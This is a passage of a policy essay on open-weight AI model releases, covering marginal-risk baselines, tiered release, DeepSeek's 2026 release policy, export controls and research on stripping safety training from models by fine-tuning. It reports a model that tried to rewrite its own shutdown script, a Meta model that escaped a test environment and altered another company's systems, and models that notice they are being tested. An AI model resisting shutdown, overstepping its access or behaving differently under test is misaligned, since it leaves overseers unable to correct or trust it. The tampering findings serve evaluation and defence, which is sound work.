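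Most of this evidence consists of examples. Kapoor and colleagues, who are sympathetic to open models, concede that the size of the economic benefits is largely undocumented. Companies don't report what they gain from running private copies, and criminals don't report their successes either. A new release also adds less for both researchers and attackers if a similar open-weight model is already available.

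### Small increases that add up

The main objection to judging each release by the risk it adds is that, as Bengio and colleagues note, successive releases can raise the total risk substantially even if each increase looks acceptable.

Suppose a regulator lets developers publish any model that increases the risk of some harm by no more than 5%, compared with the models already available. Ten developers then publish one model each, and each model raises the risk by 3% over the level left by the one before. After *n* releases the risk is

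starting risk × 1.03ⁿ

| Release | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3% | 3.0% |
| 2nd | 3% | 6.1% |
| 5th | 3% | 15.9% |
| 10th | 3% | 34.4% |

Every release passes the test, yet the total risk rises by about 34%. If the regulator had compared each model with the risk level before the first release, the second model would have failed.

Developers choose the baseline, and their choices differ. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists comparisons with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether the baseline includes today's AI models. If the baseline does include them, each new model can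 look safe while the risk from all of them together becomes unacceptable.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to the risk of their models relative to competitors' models. Some frameworks let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing to a rival with more fatal accidents. They also point out that a second, equally capable model can still add risk, because some risks grow with the number of users and attackers may combine two models to do something neither could do alone.

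Open releases make this problem worse because they are permanent. If a closed developer withdraws a dangerous model, the baseline falls, but every later developer can still cite a published model for comparison. Microsoft's framework, for example, considers what a new model adds to existing tools, including available open-weight models. One careless open release could therefore lower the standard for hosted models as well. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against judging open-weight models only by comparison with earlier open-weight models, which it calls a "slippery slope".

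Supporters of marginal risk can fairly reply that the first model is already out when the second developer decides whether to publish, so blocking the second model would prevent only the additional 3%, not the whole 6.1%. If an eleventh developer then published a model that was no more dangerous than the tenth and attracted no new users, that model would add no risk but would fail the fixed test by a wide margin. A fixed baseline would make this developer answer for risks that others created. Defences may also improve between releases, in which case the total risk would rise by less than 34% or even fall.

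The increase in risk over existing models shows what one developer's choice will change, while the increase since a fixed date shows governments when total risk has become too high. Developers could report both with little extra work. Regulators could then set a limit on total risk in advance and require a full assessment of every model near that limit, even if it adds little risk beyond the previous model. Alaga and Chen make compatible recommendations: developers should say which baseline they use, publish more about the factors behind the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

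A percentage also means little without the size of the original risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would be far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. In the worked example, a 34% increase means about 344 more victims a year if there were originally 1,000, but only three or four more if there were ten.

Nobody can yet measure changes as small as 3% for most of these threats, so a real regulator could not apply the test in the example. Tse and colleagues note that no one has set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They argue that such models need a different margin of safety because the developer can add few protections after release. Uncertainty also makes a moving baseline more dangerous. If the error in each estimate is larger than the permitted increase, a series of developers can honestly report that their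 models add no risk while the total keeps rising.

### What data would help

Better estimates have to start with how often a harm occurs without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to break an attack into steps and estimate each one from historical frequencies, past cases and expert judgement. Researchers then repeat the estimate for attackers who have a language model, and the difference is the marginal risk. For an open release, they would also need an estimate for attackers who have existing open-weight models.

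Controlled trials could supply some of those numbers. Researchers would give similar groups of people the same task, such as writing an attack for a known flaw. One group would use web search, another an older open-weight model, another a hosted model with its safeguards, and another the new model with its safeguards removed. The researchers would then compare the groups' success rates, time and cost. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment provides one such cost, about $1,000 per attack. To estimate marginal risk from that figure, researchers would need to know what the same attack costs with the other tools.

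Trials can't show what criminals do in practice, so police forces and security companies would also have to record which model an attacker used. Often they can do this only if they seize the attacker's computer or find the model online. Researchers are developing methods to tell whether one model is a modified version of another, which would help trace a malicious model back to the original release. With enough records, researchers could see whether a type of crime increased faster after a major open release than before it, and whether open-weight models account for a larger share of that crime than of overall model use.

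If trials showed that the new model gave people little advantage over existing ones, and crime records showed no change after similar releases, this would support light duties for most developers. A large advantage in the trials would justify a full assessment before release, even without any recorded crimes. For attacks that have never happened, such as a pandemic started with a model's help, estimates of the risk would have to come from trials of the separate steps and from expert judgement.

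## The view that disclosure is not enough

If an assessment shows that a planned release would add a great deal of risk, some researchers think the developer should withhold the weights until it has met certain conditions, even if it describes the danger honestly. They still want disclosure, but they also want someone to be able to act on it before anyone downloads the model.

A truthful warning does little to restrain people who intend harm. Nobody can recall published weights, but as Tse and colleagues point out, a developer can open a closed model at any time. A mistaken delay means losing some months of use, while the effects of a mistaken release may last as long as people keep copies.

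Some invented numbers show how far this reasoning goes. Suppose a developer sees a 2% chance that its model would make a disaster possible, and expects three more months of testing to catch the problem half the time. The delay costs the public 10 units of benefit a month, or 30 in all. If the disaster would do *H* units of damage, the expected saving is

0.02 × 0.5 × *H*

so waiting is worthwhile only if *H* is above 3,000, a hundred times the cost of the delay. A pandemic could easily exceed that figure, while a rise in spam would not. This is why supporters of conditions usually want them only for the most capable models.

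*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives an example of what worries people who hold this view. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. The exchange shows that a warning or a trained refusal would not have stopped him. It doesn't show that the answer was correct, or that it told him more than he could have found with a search engine.

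### Release in tiers

*Beyond the Binary*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes that openness should increase with demonstrated safety. Most models would stay open to everyone, and developers would not have to withdraw existing ones. If a leading model exceeded agreed risk limits but was clearly useful to science, its developer would let only vetted researchers download it. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already vet researchers, who have to show who they are and how they will protect the data.

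Other researchers could use a sandbox, a closed environment where they can experiment with a model without receiving its weights. The paper accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

The July 2025 paper takes its main example from that spring. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek then published, with few restrictions, an update of R1 that did better than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. The comparison shows that two companies can treat models of similar ability very differently when no common standard exists. It does not prove that R1 was as dangerous as Opus 4, because general benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge.

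*Beyond the Binary* gives no figures for the limits between tiers. It proposes that government AI safety institutes set them, because formal international standards take too long. A developer could then present a safety case, a structured argument that links precise claims about a model's safety to the evidence for them. Specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would help decide which abilities matter.

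Of the two restricted tiers, the sandbox offers more protection. A vetted researcher can leak a downloaded copy, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model. A sandbox keeps the weights on machines the developer or a trusted institution controls, so access can still end if something goes wrong. But somebody has to pay for those machines and check the applicants, and *Beyond the Binary* expects developers committed to openness to invest in this.

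### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

Tse and colleagues' framework gives developers a more detailed way to make the decision. It covers only open-weight models whose abilities in risky fields approach or match the best available. Developers are to judge four factors together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, under what rules and with what oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, from criminals to a faulty connection with other software.
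- **Enabling capability:** the abilities that make a particular harm possible, especially any whose absence would prevent it.
- **Societal resilience:** how well a society can withstand the harm and recover, for example because its networks are secure or its DNA suppliers screen orders.

A model crosses the threshold when the environment, the threats and the model's abilities together create more risk than society can absorb. The same model could be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable next year if DNA suppliers start screening every order in the meantime.

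The framework sets a lower limit on capability for an open release than for a hosted model. A host's filters and account checks reduce the chance that an ability, such as planning attacks on computer networks, leads to harm. A developer who publishes the weights has no such protection and has to account for any ability the most capable users could extract by fine-tuning.

Tse and colleagues do not quantify the difference, and they ask for an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, so two honest developers could easily reach different conclusions about the same model. They also accept that developers might raise the limits later if the open-source community proves good at spotting threats.

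The judgement places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after malicious modification | Publishes the weights with documentation and watches for reports of problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Releases in stages, limits access to approved users, or hosts the model while evaluating an open release |
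| Red | Beyond a "red line", an outcome defined in advance as unacceptable | Suspends or postpones the release and evaluates the model again |

Open and hosted models differ most in the yellow zone, because a host can usually manage this level of risk with identity checks and filters. The framework also treats any estimate of an open-weight model's remaining risk as less certain, since it depends on how well the trained safeguards survive fine-tuning. If a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer has to rely on others, such as download sites that agree to remove it.

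Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. In August 2026, citing the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good, the company first gave access to approved security partners, who evaluated it in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model through an API. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

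This order let outsiders find problems while Z.AI could still stop the release. A report published with the weights would have come too late for that. But Z.AI helped write the framework, and the framework's short account of the release includes no test results and no statement of what finding would have kept the weights private. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows that the released model still had considerable hacking ability. The stages may have given some defenders a head start, but they did not stop private users from getting that ability.

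### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The company has built its reputation on open releases, and it begins the summary by reaffirming that approach. It also describes circumstances in which it would not publish a model's weights.

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. 赵 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* that evaluators have to answer three questions in each area: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. They ask about tendencies because a model that can deceive people may rarely do so.

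DeepSeek assesses its hosted service and the downloadable weights separately. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), each needs its own approval, so a model that is safe enough to host may still not be approved for download. Before an open release, evaluators test the model again with the service's filters switched off.

DeepSeek had earlier commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. ChinaTechNews reports that in one test a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the filters on and 40% of the time without them. Tse and colleagues had left loss of control out of their list of risks that open release makes worse, for lack of substantial evidence. A single test is not conclusive, but it supports DeepSeek's decision to include loss of control.

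Evaluators then give the model a level in each area by comparing it with both the strongest models anyone can download and the leading models available only through a controlled service. 程 (2026) sets out the conditions in the most detail in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

| Level | Ability in the area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety evaluation |
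| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, a test without filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier models | A red-line analysis that shows an internally documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

At L2, DeepSeek is to prefer safeguards that still work after release. The red-line analysis follows an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news report. The analysis covers the environment, the threat source and the model's abilities, but apparently not societal resilience. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's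 *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

The policy also promises more disclosure. Every general-purpose release will come with a model card, and some will have a technical report. These documents will cover the model's intended uses, known limitations and training data. They will also confirm that DeepSeek evaluated the model under the policy, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and give the reasons for publishing. The licence and terms of use are also to cover the harms in all four risk areas. DeepSeek has mostly used the MIT licence, which does not restrict use, so it would need to change the licence or add separate terms.

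On 4 December, 观察者网 noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website and relied on copies that users had saved. By 5 December, no one had reported that DeepSeek had restored the document or explained its removal, and ChinaTechNews was still describing it as company policy. DeepSeek may have been correcting the text or reconsidering the policy. Until the company explains, outsiders can't be sure that the policy applies to its next model.

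### One model, four levels

An example with invented scores shows how the levels work. Suppose DeepSeek tests a new model without filters and rates its dangerous abilities from 0 to 100. Under the real policy, evaluators would use expert judgement to decide the level, instead of fixed numerical limits like those in this table.

| Area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Frontier models | Level |
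|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 74 | 70 | 85 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 52 | 58 | 80 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 66 | 60 | 66 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 45 | 60 | L1 |

TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) confirms that DeepSeek sets the level separately for each area. The new model equals the frontier models at manipulation, so DeepSeek must show a safety margin there before it publishes the weights. If the company looked only at overall ability, the usual evaluation would be enough, because the model's average of 58 is just below the open-weight average of 58.25.

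Suppose the red line for manipulation is a remaining risk of 50, and the evaluators estimate the model's remaining risk at 42, give or take 5. The high end of that range is 47, so they can record a margin of 3 points. If the estimate were the same but accurate only to within 10 points, the range would reach 52 and there would be no margin, so the decision depends on how much uncertainty the evaluators admit.

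Outsiders cannot check that step, because DeepSeek records the margin internally. ChinaTechNews notes that the company does not commit to publishing the full analysis for its most capable models. People who download the weights could repeat some of the ability tests and read DeepSeek's stated reasons in the model card, but they could not see how wide a margin DeepSeek required, or whether someone narrowed the range of error to make the model pass. 程 also considers how to quantify the margin an unresolved question.

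The levels also depend on what other companies release. If a competitor published an open-weight model that scored 76 for cyberattacks, the new model would drop from L2 to L1 in that area without becoming any safer. Marginal risk has the same moving-baseline problem. DeepSeek's evaluators are also supposed to record each model's contribution to cumulative risk, which could reveal the problem if they give it enough weight.

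On Moonshot's hacking test, for example, the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained on the full data did better than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and the published version did slightly worse. Under DeepSeek's rules, if that test had been the only measure and V4.1 Flash the strongest open-weight model, removing hacking material from the training data would have lowered Kimi from at least L2 to L1, but the published version was still far better at hacking than Moonshot's previous model.

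### Extending US review to open models

DeepSeek wrote its own conditions and can change them. MacCarthy, who teaches at Georgetown University, wants the US government to set conditions instead. In August 2026 he called for the federal review to include open-weight models, which it reportedly leaves out. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by NVIDIA and the Little Tech Association against restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from safety checks.

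His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, it reached the internet because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment, and then altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it began offering the model through an API. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported exclusion, publishing them would remove the new version from the review just as Meta lost the ability to withdraw it.

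MacCarthy wants Congress to eventually make the review compulsory, with public accountability, and to ban models that fail. One objection is that testing safeguards is pointless if people can remove them within minutes. He replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning them or training another model on their output. His reply is only partly convincing, because the host of a closed model can screen fine-tuning data and close accounts. The better reply is that reviewers should also test a version of the model with its trained refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. DeepSeek's policy requires switching off a service's filters, but this leaves the trained refusals in place. Removing both would let reviewers judge the model in the form criminals will have.

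### Limits of export controls

Another objection is that nobody can enforce a ban once a model's weights have spread. MacCarthy quotes the journalist Tony Peng, who expects that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the weights. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented computers, and that US law can reach those companies. A dangerous model would still circulate after a ban, but fewer people would find it.

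His answer works best for the largest models, because most people would have to rent chips to run them, and the company that owns the chips can refuse. It works less well for small models, which people can pass to a friend on a memory stick and run on their own computers.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. In his opening example, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to let any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, use its hosted models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the same order would not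 have stopped existing copies from running.

US export rules also generally exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models. The rule exempted published weights, and the Trump administration abandoned it in May. To use export controls against an open release, the government would therefore have to act before publication, which would again require some form of prior review.

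### Free speech

Requiring permission before publishing raises constitutional doubts in the United States. In the 1990s the government required a licence to export encryption software, even if the author only wanted to post the source code online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the scheme was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, which courts rarely accept. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

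Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, but nobody reads the trillions of numbers in a model's weights to learn what their author thinks. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A government could defend requiring a licence to release dangerous weights on the same ground. Researchers could answer that they publish weights so that others can study and criticise them, which is close to ordinary scientific publication.

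A licensing scheme would probably have a better chance in court if it covered few models, set clear criteria and a short deadline, and let developers appeal quickly to a judge. But American courts usually accept a duty to state plain facts about a product more readily than a duty to ask permission. This gives lawmakers a practical reason to prefer disclosure even if they think conditions would prevent more harm.

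### Competition and the power to decide

Conditions on open releases in one country may shift those releases to another. Chinese developers already make most of the leading open-weight models, so a strict American rule could weaken American developers and leave the same abilities available for download. MacCarthy would bar from the American market any model, foreign or domestic, that does not comply with US safety rules. He also wants an agreement with China on a few narrow dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and points out that the two countries already cooperate against online scam centres.

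China's developers have given some reason to think such an agreement is possible. In addition to DeepSeek's policy and Moonshot's cuts to its training data, Alibaba and Tencent have announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models, 观察者网 reports. A company may still change its mind when a competitor publishes something better. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts that voluntary promises will hold when safety conflicts with commercial interests. But even a condition that only delays a release could be useful if defenders use the extra months to fix their systems.

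Another question is who should decide whether to release a model. At DeepSeek, an ethics committee decides. It has at least seven members, drawn from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts, and ChinaTechNews reports that the teams evaluating models must be independent of those managing releases. But every permanent member works for DeepSeek, which may gain from publishing the model.

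Safety institutes would have less to gain, but they would still have to choose between experts who disagree. *Beyond the Binary* compares two American reports on AI and biological weapons. Both found that current systems could not create such a weapon without substantial human expertise. The National Academies of Sciences studied specialised biological design tools and saw little immediate danger, while RAND studied general language models and warned that they were quickly approaching expert level. An institute that relied on the National Academies report might let developers publish a model that it would hold back if it relied on RAND's.

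A government decision might be no easier for outsiders to check than a company's. MacCarthy calls the present US programme secretive, and evaluators who work with classified information could not publish all their reasons. *Beyond the Binary* suggests that safety institutes turn such findings into guidance for other countries that leaves out the sensitive details. An institute could also publish the test methods, the limit that applied and the outcome, which would give the public more information about the decision than DeepSeek's internal record of its safety margin does.

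## Whether a developer can know the risks of modified copies

A fuller model card, a comparison with existing models and a rule about when to withhold weights all require someone to measure what a model could do after outsiders have modified it. Developers can show that a modified copy would be dangerous, and they can be fairly sure that trained refusals won't last. But they cannot prove that nobody will ever get more capability from the weights than their own testers did.

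### What a test of the released version misses

When a model refuses a request, testers learn little about whether it could have answered. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, reports the argument that safety training often suppresses abilities without removing them from the weights.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports how OpenAI's gpt-oss performed on questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI's researchers then trained a copy to comply and to be better at biology, and it scored above the roughly 20% they expected of human experts. A model card that gave only the first score would have been accurate but badly misleading about modified copies.

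The relation between the possible tests is simple:

ability as released ≤ best result the testers reach ≤ best result anyone could reach

A test of the released version gives only a lower bound on what a modified copy can do. In a worst-case evaluation, testers raise that bound by modifying the model themselves and reporting the most dangerous result. If a released model solves 10% of a set of dangerous tasks and three modified versions solve 35%, 50% and 42%, the testers know that a modified copy can solve at least 50%.

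A developer who runs tampering tests still doesn't know the maximum risk from modified copies. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) accept in *Deep Ignorance* that even their strongest attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case. Tse and colleagues write that tampering tests provide "tighter upper bounds", but this would be true only if no attacker could do better than the testers.

Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that removing safeguards increases a model's dangerous ability more in larger models. Tests of the released version may therefore be least informative for the largest models. Another problem is that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

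Testing a model through its developer's own service can be even more misleading because the service adds filters. Lipphardt (2026) found that the web interfaces of major commercial models moderate content more strictly than their APIs do. ChinaTechNews reported that the provider's filters also made a DeepSeek model behave better in Concordia AI's 2026 shutdown test.

### How well refusals survive tampering

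For years researchers could not easily compare claims about tamper resistance, because each team chose its own attacks and measures. According to Casper and colleagues, developers of defences often report that their models withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. When other researchers attack such defences, the best withstand only several hundred steps (small updates to the weights).

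In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test and used it to apply nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 to which other researchers had added defences. The tampering methods included fine-tuning on harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data and interfering with a model's internal values while it runs. The team tried 40 settings for each combination of model and method, for a total of about 7,560 trials.

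They scored each modified model from 0 to 1 according to how fully, specifically and convincingly it answered harmful requests. Tampering can also damage a model so badly that it would be of little use to a criminal, so they counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. When they pushed one model, Qwen3-8B, towards harmful answers without this limit, its score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

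All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. The best of the five defences lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the model with that defence got only about 18% on the general test before any tampering, against about 45% for the undefended version. Part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format. In a separate experiment, the team applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood all the attacks while leaving the model useful.

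The results depended heavily on the strength of the attack. Against a deliberately weak attack, one carefully tuned defence cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. In the same experiment, all the defended models scored at least 0.82 after a full-strength attack. A developer could publish only the first result, which is accurate, and call the model tamper-resistant.

The harm score measures whether an answer is willing, detailed and convincing, but a convincing recipe may not work. The models tested were also small. Hossain and colleagues ran a few trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters and found them about as easy to tamper with as the smaller ones, but the leading open-weight models have more than a trillion. Even so, the results are consistent enough that a developer should assume people can remove a new model's refusals unless strong evidence shows otherwise. It is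 harder to know how much a model without refusals can help someone do.

### Damage by accident

TamperBench also measured the accidental damage that Tse and colleagues warn about. After fine-tuning on harmless data, an ordinary Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters had an average harm score of 0.35, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. For each method, Hossain and colleagues reported the most harmful result from the 40 settings they tried, so a company that fine-tunes a model once would probably do less damage.

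O'Brien and colleagues found a similar effect when they fine-tuned models on encyclopedia text. Some of the models had received extra training to suppress knowledge related to biological weapons. That protection quickly stopped working, even though the new text was unrelated to biological weapons.

Derivatives can change in other ways. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that a DeepSeek model denied there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs in China. A derivative made by other people said that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in such camps. Many readers would call that an improvement, but the original developer's description no longer fits the derivative.

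Accidental damage is easier to estimate than damage from deliberate tampering, because nobody is searching for the worst result. A developer could fine-tune its model on a few common kinds of harmless data, test the refusals again and publish the change. Downstream developers would then have a rough idea of what to expect, but would still need to test their own versions.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

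Removing a model's refusals shows what it can already do. A serious attacker might also train it to get better at something dangerous. OpenAI examined both kinds of modification before it released gpt-oss, and few developers have published anything comparable.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and millions of dollars to spend on computing. The attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. The researchers acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods. They trained one copy of the larger gpt-oss model on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 practice hacking challenges.

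They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On further tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the two did about equally well on average.

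The researchers also compared gpt-oss with three rival open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The modified gpt-oss was generally the best of the four at biology, though its lead was often small. On most tests, at least one rival roughly matched gpt-oss as it was before the extra training. OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological abilities already available, but would not greatly advance them.

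The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. In simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed an attack without hints. On professional-level challenges, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

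The researchers did not modify the three rival models in the comparison, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with them. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, which is the safer direction for an error. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for the SecureBio tests. The researchers also used small training sets and fairly simple tools, and did not try to restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A determined attacker might therefore have got more out of gpt-oss than the researchers did.

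A developer can know most about the worst case when its model is still far from dangerous, so the two halves of the study support different degrees of confidence. A score of zero on the simulated networks after that much effort is good evidence that gpt-oss could not have carried out a complex attack by itself in 2025. The biology results were much closer to the level that would have caused concern, so a few points of error mattered more. Developers of closed models have the same difficulty. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive tests, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

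### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer could predict the behaviour of modified copies more confidently if the model had never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. One version of the filter used keywords to find suspicious documents, then a small classifier to decide which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

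The filtered models did as well as the ordinary one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, over ten times as much as models with defences added after training. The encyclopedia text that undid those added defences had no effect on the filtered models.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, such as a scientific paper pasted into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that an added defence could prevent this, but no model they tested withstood an attacker who both supplied the information and fine-tuned the model.

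Ten thousand steps also requires little computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker with suitable training data could reverse this safeguard for less than $100 of computing time. The data may be the main obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the collection they used for their attacks, with its accompanying tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and that a truly dangerous one might be harder to assemble. But if one group published such a collection, the cost would fall sharply for everyone else.

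Filtering training data offers little protection when the removed data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, the effect of a mutation. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predictions about viruses and hardly affected their other predictions. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost ability. This cost at most about $80, even for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters.

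A newer method may make the missing knowledge harder to teach. Glarou and Jaggi (*DETER*, 2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. They filtered it out of the training data and also suppressed it while the model learned everything else. They then needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring a model with 1 billion parameters up to the level of an unfiltered one as they did after filtering alone. Nobody yet knows whether the method would work for a model a thousand times larger.

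Filtering is hard to do well at that scale. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) points out that developers struggle to get accurate labels for harmful material in very large collections. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often sit inside harmless documents. Removing whole documents therefore discards useful text. Partial filtering may have little effect. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model was about as good at biology as they would have expected without the cut.

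Hacking may be an especially hard case because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate what attackers need from what defenders need. Moonshot's hacking result for Kimi K3.1 Pro applies only to the released model, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning would reverse the company's cuts.

### What an accurate risk statement contains

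A claim such as "the risk of misuse is low" omits most of what these studies show to be important. A reader needs to know which modifications the testers tried, how much effort they spent, which other models they used for comparison, how uncertain the result is and when they obtained it. The gpt-oss study covers all five points, with some gaps.

| Part of the statement | What OpenAI reported | What remained open |
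|---|---|---|
| Modifications tested | Training to comply with harmful requests; further training in biology and hacking | More elaborate tools; restoring the filtered biology texts |
| Effort | A skilled team with OpenAI's training methods and an assumed budget in the millions of dollars | Results for cheaper attacks |
| Comparison models | o3 and three rival open-weight models | The rivals' abilities after similar modification |
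| Uncertainty | Margins of error, some several points wide | How well the tests predict real harm |
| Date | 2025, on a nearly finished version of the model | Anything discovered later |

The list of modifications should also include those that nobody tried. Most research covers fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues point out that people can also weaken safeguards by merging models, removing parts of a model or compressing its weights to save memory. Many users compress a model just to make it fit on their machine, so testers should test compressed versions even if they don't expect an attack.

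The number of fine-tuning steps does not fully measure the effort an attack takes. An attack may need little computing time but expensive data, as with the models in *Deep Ignorance*, or it may succeed only after hundreds of attempts. It would be more useful to report the best result at two or three levels of effort, such as an amateur with $100, a small team with $10,000 and an organisation with $1 million. Readers could then see whether almost anyone could carry out a dangerous attack or only a few could.

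Margins of error show how much a score might change if the testers ran the same test again, but not whether success at a harmless laboratory puzzle predicts success at making a weapon, or whether a better attack exists. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a better attack exists, so the developer should describe that possibility in words and avoid presenting the best result so far as the maximum.

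A short statement for gpt-oss could read, "In 2025, a skilled team with a large budget made this model comply with nearly all harmful requests and raised its biological abilities to about the level of o3. Its hacking ability stayed below o3's. Other methods might achieve more." This is less reassuring than "low risk", but more useful to a downstream developer or regulator. It doesn't settle how much of the supporting detail the developer should make public.

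### How a risk statement ages

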